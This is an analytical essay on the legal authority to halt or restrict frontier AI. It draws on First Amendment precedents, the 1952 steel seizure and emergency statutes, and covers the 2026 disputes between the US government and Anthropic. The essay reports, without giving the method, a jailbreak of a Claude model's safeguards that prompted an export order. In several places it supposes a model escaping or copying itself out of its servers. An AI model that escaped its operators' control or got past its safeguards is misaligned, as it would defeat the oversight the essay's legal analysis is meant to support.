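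The government had strong legal authority to act against *The Progressive* but weak authority to act against the cryptographers. Congress had passed the Atomic Energy Act with nuclear secrets in mind, while the threats of 1977 stretched an arms export law to cover academic papers. The evidence of danger also differed. Everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, and the magazine's experts could dispute whether the article would help anyone build one. Strong encryption could hide the messages of foreign armies and criminals, but the NSA would not reveal much about how often this happened. Encryption also has civilian uses, and the weak versions made for export exposed ordinary users to theft.

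Private agreement with the magazine failed because Knoll and Morland rejected the government's view of the danger. The cryptographers' voluntary review worked better, but software companies had stronger reasons to resist than professors did. The government tried a milder measure with the magazine, asking it to remove only the technical passages. The January 2000 encryption rule suggests that requiring notice would have been enough for published source code all along.

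*The Progressive* got a hearing before Judge Warren within weeks, where it was given reasons for the restriction and a chance to reply, although he heard some of the argument in closed court. Exporters who were refused a licence had no comparable hearing. Neither restriction had a good rule for when it would end. Restricted data stays secret until officials release it, and the export rules had no end date.

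Both restrictions became pointless once other people had the information. The US and its allies were more successful at slowing the spread of nuclear weapons when they controlled uranium, plutonium and the equipment for making them. For AI, the closest equivalent is advanced chips. A published method or a set of downloaded weights is more like Morland's article, because an order against one publisher does nothing about copies other people already have.

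### The tests a court might apply

A judge would first ask whether the order restricted speech. If it did not, the First Amendment would require no special justification, although the developer could still argue that the order lacked statutory authority or violated property and due process rights. If it did restrict speech, the judge would choose among three main tests.

| Test | When it applies | What the government must show |
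| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior restraint | An order or licensing rule stops speech before it occurs | For an order on security grounds, direct, immediate and irreparable harm; for a licensing system, clear standards, short deadlines and prompt review by a judge |
| Strict scrutiny | A rule targets speech because of its content | A compelling aim and no less restrictive way to achieve it |
| Intermediate scrutiny | A rule targets conduct and limits speech only as a side effect | An important aim unrelated to suppressing ideas, and a burden on speech not much greater than needed |

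The lighter, intermediate test comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who burned his draft card in protest. The law protected the draft system and applied regardless of what the person meant to express. Governments usually lose under strict scrutiny and often win under the *O'Brien* test, so much of the argument over an AI halt would be about which test applies.

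An order against publishing a training method would be the hardest to defend, since it would be a prior restraint. Officials might want one alongside a halt because a better method lets others train a strong model on fewer chips. *The Progressive* is the closest precedent in the government's favour, but it helps only a little, because Congress has passed no equivalent of the restricted data rules for AI and a general method for training models has far more peaceful uses than a bomb design. Officials might be able to block a paper with precise instructions for a specific attack, but they would probably fail to block one on making training cheaper, even if it helped developers build dangerous models sooner.

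An order to stop training looks much more like a rule about conduct, because it bars a company from running certain computations in a data centre, whatever the model would later write. Developers could reply, as Barthold (2026) does in *AI + 1A*, that a company makes expressive choices when it selects training data, sets a model's aims and designs its guardrails, and that these choices deserve the protection the Supreme Court gave to social media companies' editorial decisions in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). They could also draw on Özden (2026), who cites a 2023 ruling that a state could not force a web designer to create wedding sites she objected to, and argues in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make* that the Pentagon's demands on Anthropic were similarly unconstitutional. This second argument works better against orders about how a model must behave than against a halt,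 which does not make the developer create anything.

Barthold's argument is better, but it proves less than developers need. A newspaper's choice of articles is expressive, but fire inspectors can still close its printing plant. A limit on computing power or measured capability would apply to models regardless of their outlook, so a judge would probably apply nothing stricter than the *O'Brien* test, which a well-drafted order could pass. The developers' best precedent might be a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on newspapers' paper and ink because it singled out the press and fell on only a few large publishers. A frontier limit would also fall on a few companies, so the government would have to show that it chose them because of the danger their models posed. If officials ordered a developer to stop training a model because they disliked its politics, the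 order would face strict scrutiny and almost certainly fail.

Model weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is, because nobody can read billions of numbers and learn what the developer thinks. An article on Lawfare, a legal affairs site, draws the same distinction, arguing that people use source code to share ideas while weights function only as instructions for a machine. Another Lawfare article argues the opposite, that rules aimed at language models should face strict scrutiny. The case for protection has some merit, since researchers do exchange weights to study how models work. But a developer in New Jersey would now have to prove that its weights were expressive, and under *Corley* the government could reply that it was restricting only what the weights could do.

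Even if a court treated model weights as speech, the government would have a good reason to act before release, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Warren's disparity of risk applies better to weights than it did to the magazine article, provided the government can show what the model can do. But a permanent system for approving releases should have the safeguards that the *Bernstein* panel found missing.

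Laws requiring developers to publish information are a milder alternative to all these orders. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn that such laws may also violate the First Amendment, and describe California as an early test.

### Whether a model's answers are speech

An order to stop a model from answering questions affects users as well as the developer. Barthold argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, so the model itself need not have rights. Opponents say that speech requires a person who means something by it. The National Constitution Center reports that Megan Garcia, who sued over her teenage son's suicide, argued that chatbots cannot have speech rights. She cited a 1983 case in which the court doubted that a talking cat had such rights.

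In May 2025, Anne Conway, the judge in Garcia's case, was "not prepared" to hold that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech "at this stage" (WUFT, 2025), but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive it. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her decision. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* noted in July 2026 that the courts had still given no definitive answer.

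Rulings since then have not settled it either. Minnesota passed a law that lets the state fine companies up to $500,000 each time they let a user make a realistic nude image of an identifiable person. Musk's company xAI sued, and in September a federal judge refused to suspend the law, saying that the constitutional issues "are complex", according to MPR News (2026). The judge did not decide those issues and focused on how long xAI had waited to sue, as Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) complained. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit blocked enforcement during the appeal in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, expects the case to clarify some of the limits on regulating AI.

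Hansen, in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*, reported that a federal judge in Montana ruled in September for a political group accused of breaking a state law on election deepfakes. The group was using AI to convey its own message, which is an easier case for First Amendment protection than a chatbot's answer to a stranger. By contrast, a court in California declined in August to block limits on personalised social media feeds for children. Masnick (2026), in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, attacked the judge for protecting a platform's decision to remove posts but not its decision to recommend them. If other courts agree with the judge, developers will find it harder to claim that everything a model produces reflects their editorial choices.

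Given this uncertainty, a government would be wise to assume that a model's answers have some protection. A court might then compare an order to withdraw a model with two Supreme Court cases. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down an order that had shut a scandal sheet because of what it printed. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), it let officials close a bookshop where prostitution was taking place, since the closure had nothing to do with books. Withdrawing a model because it had broken out of its servers would resemble *Arcara*, while withdrawing one because it explained how to attack a bank would be closer to *Near*, since the danger lay in what the model told people.

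The government could still win the second case if the threat were serious, but it would have to explain why it had silenced a model that also helps people write essays and learn chemistry when it could have blocked the dangerous answers. Users may raise such claims even if the developer does not. After the export order that took two Claude models offline in June, a legal technology company argued in its suit that the model and its answers were "informational materials", according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

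### Whether there is a right to research

The Supreme Court has never recognised a general constitutional right to do research. The case for one starts from the right to publish, because a government could suppress an unwelcome finding by banning the work that would produce it. The court accepted a similar point about journalism in 1972, saying that press freedom would mean little without some protection for gathering news. It has also called academic freedom a special concern of the First Amendment. During the dispute over gene-splicing, the law professor John Robertson used similar arguments to defend a right to research, but accepted that the state could prevent harm from the experiments themselves.

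The case against a First Amendment right to experiment is that an experiment is an act and can hurt people who never agreed to it. In 1965 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on travel to Cuba, ruling against a man who wanted to see conditions there for himself. It said the right to speak does not include an unlimited right to gather information. Officials also regulate experiments on human subjects, animals and dangerous germs, and few people think the First Amendment forbids this. Even an explicit right to do research would have limits. Germany's constitution states that research is free, yet in 2010 its constitutional court upheld strict rules on genetically modified crops that also covered scientific field trials.

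Robertson's distinction between a dangerous experiment and unwelcome knowledge is sound, and a halt on AI training has a fair chance of being justified under it. Officials who fear that a model will escape during training are regulating a dangerous procedure. Their case is much weaker if they fear that researchers will learn how to build better models, because then they are trying to stop knowledge. A limit on large training runs is mostly a limit on a dangerous procedure. A ban on small experiments would be harder to justify, because a run on a few chips poses little danger in itself and officials would mainly be worried about what researchers might learn from it.

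## What the steel seizure of 1952 says about a president acting alone

The First Amendment may allow a limit on large training runs, but someone still needs the power to impose one. Congress could pass a law. The leading case on whether a president could act without such a law is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1952 the steel companies and their workers' union failed to agree on a contract, and President Truman seized the mills to protect war production. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so.

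### How the seizure came about

While the United States was fighting in Korea, the United Steelworkers planned to strike when their contracts ran out on 31 December 1951. Federal mediators could not settle the dispute, so Truman sent it to the Wage Stabilization Board, which oversaw pay during the war. The union stayed at work while the board studied the case. The board recommended a pay rise, but the companies refused to grant it unless the government let them raise steel prices by more than its price controls allowed. On 4 April 1952 the union called a national strike for 9 April.

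A few hours before the strike, Truman ordered Charles Sawyer, the secretary of commerce, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. He wrote in the order that nearly all weapons needed steel and that a stoppage would put troops in combat in more danger. Sawyer told the company presidents to stay on as managers for the government. Truman reported to Congress the next morning and again 12 days later, but Congress did nothing. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district judge ruled for them on 30 April, and the Supreme Court agreed on 2 June by six votes to three.

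### Why Truman lost

Justice Hugo Black wrote in the majority opinion (reproduced by FindLaw) that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Truman's lawyers did not claim that a statute authorised the seizure. They relied on his constitutional roles as chief executive and commander in chief. Black answered that taking private property to prevent a strike was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities". He also objected that Truman was carrying out his own policy rather than one Congress had adopted. Black had no doubt that Congress could have authorised the same seizure.

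Congress had already provided other ways to deal with such strikes. Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, Truman could have appointed a board of inquiry and then asked a court to delay the strike for up to 80 days. While debating that law, Congress had rejected an amendment that would have let the government seize plants. Two other statutes allowed seizures, but only under conditions Truman had not met. One was the Defense Production Act, whose seizure procedure the government called "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming".

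These unused procedures counted heavily against Truman. A president who acts on a problem Congress has not considered may be filling a gap, but he overrules Congress if he replaces a procedure it has already chosen. Truman had a reasonable excuse, since the union had already put off its strike for 100 days, longer than Taft-Hartley could have delayed it. Justice Harold Burton replied that it did not matter whether the two procedures were equivalent, because neither authorized a seizure of the mills.

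### Jackson's three categories

Later courts have relied most on a concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who had been President Roosevelt's attorney general. Jackson argued that a president's power depends on the position Congress has taken. If Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its maximum. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result is likely to depend more on events than on legal theory. If the action conflicts with what Congress wants, the president's power is "at its lowest ebb", and he can win only if the Constitution puts the subject beyond Congress's control.

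Jackson considered the president's power to be at its "lowest ebb" in the steel seizure because Congress had passed three sets of rules on such seizures and Truman had followed none of them. The government cited Roosevelt's 1941 seizure of an aircraft plant in California, when Jackson was attorney general. Jackson replied that the plant had been making arms under government contracts, and that a judge is not bound by what he earlier argued as an advocate.

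Jackson also refused to recognise a general emergency power. He suspected the framers of the Constitution had feared that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies". Congress could grant such powers quickly when a crisis required them, and by 1939 the attorney general could list 99 statutes that did so. Jackson thought emergency powers were compatible with free government only if they were controlled by someone other than the official using them.

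At least five of the nine justices did not rule out a president acting alone in a worse crisis. Burton pointed out that the country was not facing an imminent invasion or attack. Justice Tom Clark thought a president could act alone in a grave emergency if Congress had laid down no procedure for it, and the three dissenters would have upheld the seizure. A president who cut the power to a data centre to stop a model from copying itself to outside servers would be acting unlawfully under Black's reasoning. Clark's reasoning would give the president a respectable defence for the first few days, but that defence would weaken with each week in which Congress could have acted.

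### Stopping work instead of continuing it

Truman wanted the mills to keep producing, while a halt would make a developer stop. Black's reasoning covers both, because in each case the president makes a rule for private business that Congress has not made. But the two orders affect owners differently.

When the government seizes a plant, the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay the owner just compensation. Justice William Douglas argued that only Congress could authorise the steel seizure because only Congress could pay for it. An owner who is ordered to stop work keeps the property and has a weaker claim to compensation. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered most American gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could go to metals the war effort needed, and the Supreme Court held in 1958 that the government owed the owners nothing. A president who ordered a halt to AI development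 might therefore not need money from Congress, in which case the check that Douglas relied on would not apply.

The gold mine order is a useful precedent for a halt because officials used wartime powers over scarce resources to close a lawful industry. But Congress had declared war and granted those powers by statute. The officials also acted because they wanted to move workers to more urgent mines, not because they thought gold was dangerous.

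### The powers a president might use

A president who wanted to halt a training run would look for a statute that authorized it, because under Jackson's scheme presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action. The table lists four possible statutes.

| Power | What it lets the president order | Does it reach a training run in the US? | Weakest point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
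| Defense Production Act, Title I | Companies must put defence contracts first, and officials may allocate materials, services and facilities | Perhaps, through control of chips or data centres | Congress designed it to supply the country's defence, not to keep resources idle |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A ban on dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest | Not if the run is purely domestic | It requires a foreign threat and a foreign interest |
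| Communications Act, section 606(c) | The closure or takeover of radio stations in an emergency | Almost certainly not | A data centre is not a radio station |
| Procurement powers | The removal of a company's products from government systems | No | The developer can keep training models for other customers |

Title I of the Defense Production Act comes closest to authorising a president to halt AI development. Its priorities power lets the government move its orders to the front of a company's queue. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, calls this the Act's workhorse. The allocations power lets the president distribute "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defence. The government used this second power during the Korean War to ration metals such as copper and aluminium between military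 and civilian production. According to the Institute for Law & AI, no administration has used it since the end of the Cold War.

The institute described two ways to turn Title I into a partial licensing system for AI. Officials could allocate chips only to developers that met their conditions, or they could order developers that didn't meet them to prioritize other work over dangerous models. The institute called this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the law.

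Officials could also try to stop a training run by placing defence orders for the data centre it uses, leaving it without chips. Renting 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each for 180 days would cost $864 million (the figures are invented). But a court could ask whether the government really needed the computing power, and the developer could look for chips elsewhere.

Some critics of earlier AI reporting rules argued that the Act is about production and cannot support restrictions. The institute found that argument legally dubious, and rationing does restrict people. But rationing copper denies it to one user so that another can have it, whereas a halt on training would leave the chips idle or send them to other commercial work. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the president must also find that a material is scarce and essential to national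 defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to the civilian market. Advanced chips are scarce, but a halt would not get them to the armed forces. If a court decided that Congress had meant only to increase or redirect supply, the president's power could fall from its maximum to its lowest ebb.

A president could not use the Act to seize a data centre as Truman seized the mills. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that Congress let the Act's title on requisitioning property expire in 1953.

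### Whether the Defense Production Act is still in force

The Defense Production Act will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it again. It was due to expire on 30 September, but a temporary spending bill extended it for as long as the temporary funding lasts, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the bill, *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027*. President Trump signed the bill in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. In October he turned to the Act to increase petrol and diesel production, CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reported.

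A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would renew the Act until 2031. The bill would also limit the priorities power to national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This would be a modest restraint, since the president can declare a national emergency himself.

If the Defense Production Act lapsed, as it did for some weeks in late 2025, the president would lose the Title I power to compel companies and so could not use it to impose a pause on AI developers. The president could still help developers agree on a pause by approving a voluntary agreement under section 708, which the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* lists among the few sections that do not expire.

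### Emergency economic powers and the tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat regulate or prohibit many dealings in foreign-owned property. A president might use it to stop a developer from taking money from a foreign state. But it would not cover an American company training a model in Texas with its own money and chips. The government could say that China might steal the weights, which is a foreign threat, but it would still need a foreign interest in the property it wanted to control.

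The history of the 1977 act also counts against using it for a domestic halt. In March 1933 President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country, relying on a 1917 law about trade with wartime enemies, and Congress approved the closure within days. When Congress wrote the 1977 act for peacetime emergencies, it left out the power over purely domestic transactions that presidents had claimed under the older law. A president who used the act to halt a purely domestic training run would therefore be claiming a power that Congress had chosen not to give, the situation in which Jackson said presidential power is at its lowest ebb.

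In February 2026 the Supreme Court read the act narrowly even for foreign trade. Trump had used it to tax imports from most of the world, citing drug trafficking and trade deficits. *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) held, by six votes to three, that a power to "regulate" importation does not include a power to impose tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the opinion, which Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

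Roberts also applied the major questions doctrine, under which courts will not read a statute as giving the executive a power of vast economic or political significance unless Congress granted it clearly. He wrote that "there is no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes" (quoted in Reason's *The Supreme Court Just Struck Down Trump's 'Emergency' Tariffs*, 2026). According to Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026), only Gorsuch and Barrett joined him in relying on the doctrine, while the other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough.

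An order halting all frontier training would plainly raise a major question, since it would stop the main work of some of the world's most valuable companies. The government would need to find clear permission in a law that does not mention AI. The government would have two decent replies. Rozenshtein notes that Congress openly wrote the Defense Production Act to direct the economy, so compulsion in itself would not surprise anyone. Justice Brett Kavanaugh also argued in a 2025 case that the major questions doctrine should not apply to national security. These replies would work better for a short order against one dangerous run than for a standing limit on the whole industry, which would look much more like legislation.

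### Why a radio law does not help

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 probably doesn't let the president shut down the computer chips used for AI. After proclaiming a war, a threat of war or another national emergency, the president may close radio stations and certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation at frequencies from 10 kilohertz to 100 gigahertz. Computer chips emit some radiation in that range, but the devices must also be suitable as navigational aids beyond five miles, because Congress was worried about enemy aircraft following radio signals.

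The Institute for Law & AI ranks the section among the less promising authorities. A neighbouring clause, which covers communication by wire during a war or threat of war, might let a president cut a data centre's outside connections. That would interrupt customers' access to a hosted model, but a training run inside the building could continue. A president who claimed broader power would be in the twilight zone at best, since Congress has given no sign that it meant a law about radio and telephones to cover computation.

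### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Trump administration threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act and then used procurement law against it. The Pentagon had been using Claude in military operations since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and demanded that Anthropic accept such a term by 27 February, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

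At the meeting Hegseth threatened to use the Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein thought the legal answer depended on what the government demanded. If it wanted the existing Claude without the contractual limits, the broad wording of the allocations power arguably favoured the government. If it wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards, that looked more like an order for a new product, which the Act does not clearly allow. A halt would fit neither case, because the government would not be demanding a product.

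Rozenshtein also pointed out that the threat could work without a court upholding it. The same is true of a threatened halt. A developer that stops a training run to avoid an order has no written decision to challenge.

Anthropic did not give in. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, with six months to phase it out, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of its systems. The administration also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including non-military business. Rozenshtein had already noted the contradiction in treating Claude as a supply-chain risk while claiming that national defence could not do without it.

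Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two procurement statutes. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) covers the Californian case, which concerned the older statute. The judge, Rita Lin, issued a provisional ruling for Anthropic in March and a final one in August. Lin wrote that "the record is slim" on the government's justification (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She found that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising the government, and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its model. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she considered the designation unlawful retaliation.

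The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington under a 2018 law on government supply-chain security. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the designation two to one. The majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, objecting that a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a supply-chain risk under the statute, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain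 risk* (2026).

Lin's ruling remained in effect after the appeals court's decision. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

The September ruling would help a president halt AI development less than it might seem to. The judges let the Pentagon decide what to use in its own systems, a power Congress had given it. Anthropic kept training and selling models throughout the dispute. Lin's ruling may matter more, because it shows how a president's motives can defeat an order. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". If he later halted one of its training runs over a real danger, its lawyers would quote that remark to argue that he was punishing the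 company again.

### The six questions for the mills and the Pentagon

No law authorised Truman's seizure. In the Anthropic case, the Pentagon relied on statutes, but judges disagree about whether they cover a supplier that openly refuses some uses. In 1952 the government plausibly feared that a steel strike would endanger soldiers in Korea. Yet after the ruling the steelworkers struck for more than seven weeks and American forces fought on, which suggests the government had overstated how quickly a stoppage would lead to disaster. The appeals court found ample support for the Pentagon's fears about Anthropic, while Judge Lin found very little.

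Private agreement had failed in both disputes. The steel companies and the union both wanted a contract but disagreed about money. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about what a model should do, which is closer to the disagreement between Meta and the developers that want to slow down. Both administrations had milder options. Truman could have sought the 80-day delay, and the Pentagon could have ended its contract and bought from Anthropic's rivals without telling contractors to shun the company.

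The steel companies got a better explanation and a faster appeal than Anthropic did. Truman published his reasons and invited Congress to act, and the companies had a final ruling within eight weeks. Anthropic received its notice by email the day after Hegseth's formal decision, and its appeal was still unresolved nine months later.

Neither order had a defined end. Jackson complained that if the government took over the mills, nobody could tell "on what contingency it would end", and Lin described Trump's order to the agencies as permanent. A president who halted a training run could easily avoid this fault by setting an end date a few weeks away and asking Congress to decide before then whether to extend the halt.

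## The US order that took two Claude models offline in June 2026

In June 2026 the Trump administration took two of Anthropic's Claude models offline without declaring an emergency or asking Congress for a new power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued a letter under export control law, then withdrew the controls 18 days later. The letter stopped access to finished models but left Anthropic free to train new ones. Lutnick was reacting to a reported flaw in one company's safeguards, not to developers' failure to agree on a common safety standard.

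### From a voluntary review to an order

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which mostly concerns defending computer networks against AI-assisted attacks. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he gave agencies 60 days to design a review of new models. The director of the NSA would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model was a "covered frontier model". Its developer could then let the government examine it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which officials would help to choose. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* reports that officials had first planned on 90 days rather than 30, and that Trump did not define a trusted partner or say how long the public would wait after the partners got the model.

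Developers could decline to take part. Trump added that nothing in this section of the order authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the disclaimer applied only to that section, and another clause preserved agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

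Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. The company could legally have kept serving Americans. But the order took effect at once and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) put the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions.

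Two weeks later Lutnick sent a second letter that let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter also let foreign employees of Anthropic and of those companies and agencies use the model, but it did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models.

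| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | The general public | Project Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions |
| 1 July | The general public | Approved US organisations, while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government |

Anthropic made four promises in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It would give officials early access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, and lend staff to help with the tests. It would tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. It would provide research teams and computing power for joint work on security. It would also help write a voluntary standard for the industry.

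*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to detect and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick's description of these promises sounded more like a set of conditions than a bargain, and he wrote that he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic fell short. He had used an order about two models to get promises that also covered future ones.

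### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case, which Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. In Sacks's account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

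Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said the evaluators worked at the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

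Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow: it unlocked one kind of behaviour, not the model's dangerous abilities in general. It had turned up a few minor software flaws that were already known. Over the next two weeks, the company gave the same material to weaker models, and several found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could do that too, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic added that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

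Both sides' arguments depend on whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic named the models it had compared, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The government has published no evidence. On the public record, Anthropic has the stronger argument, though it was judging its own product. But officials could reasonably fear that someone would widen a small gap in the safeguards, because the model behind them could, by Anthropic's own description, find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

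Semafor reported that officials also thought Anthropic had shared Mythos with partners too closely linked to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company. Export law is much better suited to that problem than to a jailbreak. This concern might also explain why the letter covered Mythos 5 when Amazon's report was about Fable 5.

Anthropic fixed the reported flaw by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

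### How Lutnick treated a model as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of dual-use goods, software and technology. Until 2026, officials applied it to AI almost entirely by controlling chips. The Biden administration added model weights to the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped that rule that May. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the June letter as the first time the department had treated a model itself as controlled technology.

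That step is already open to challenge. Under the regulations, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Plans for a missile part qualify because someone needs them to make the part. Lutnick's letter did not name any item that people needed Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to make or use.

Lutnick imposed the licence requirement through an is-informed letter, which takes effect immediately. The department often sends such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. He named two sources of authority. One is a regulation, section 744.22(b), that covers items at risk of reaching military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this choice odd, because he applied the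 requirement to foreigners from every country. A hospital in Britain, for example, needed a licence.

The other source, a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, fits a new AI model more naturally. But four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the act sets out for such controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Kessler later said that other departments had not reviewed the is-informed letter and that such letters do not need their approval. He was describing the bureau's general practice, which does not settle whether Lutnick could use the section on emerging technologies without following its procedure.

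Lutnick used the deemed export rule to apply the order to foreigners inside the United States. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule plausibly covers an Indian engineer in San Francisco who works directly with a model's weights, because she could take the technology itself.

### Why using a model remotely may not be an export

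Customers of a hosted model send questions and get answers but never receive the weights. BIS said in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal the technology and that potential access is not enough. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet, without sending them the software, was not an export. The opinions are still on the bureau's website, according to Mayer Brown. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use. The bill would have been unnecessary if the Commerce Department already had that power.

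The government could make two arguments in reply. The first is that access gradually gives away the technology through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies do this. But the export rules already allow a similar leak. Engineers can reconstruct some of a program's source code from its object code, the version that machines run, yet giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export.

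Rozenshtein suggests the better argument, that some of the answers are themselves technology. If a model gives someone the information needed to develop a cyberattack tool that is on the control list, that information has left the company. This could justify controlling dangerous answers, but Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole, so a Canadian needed a licence even to ask Fable 5 for a recipe. To defend a ban that broad, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, which depends on disputed facts about the jailbreak.

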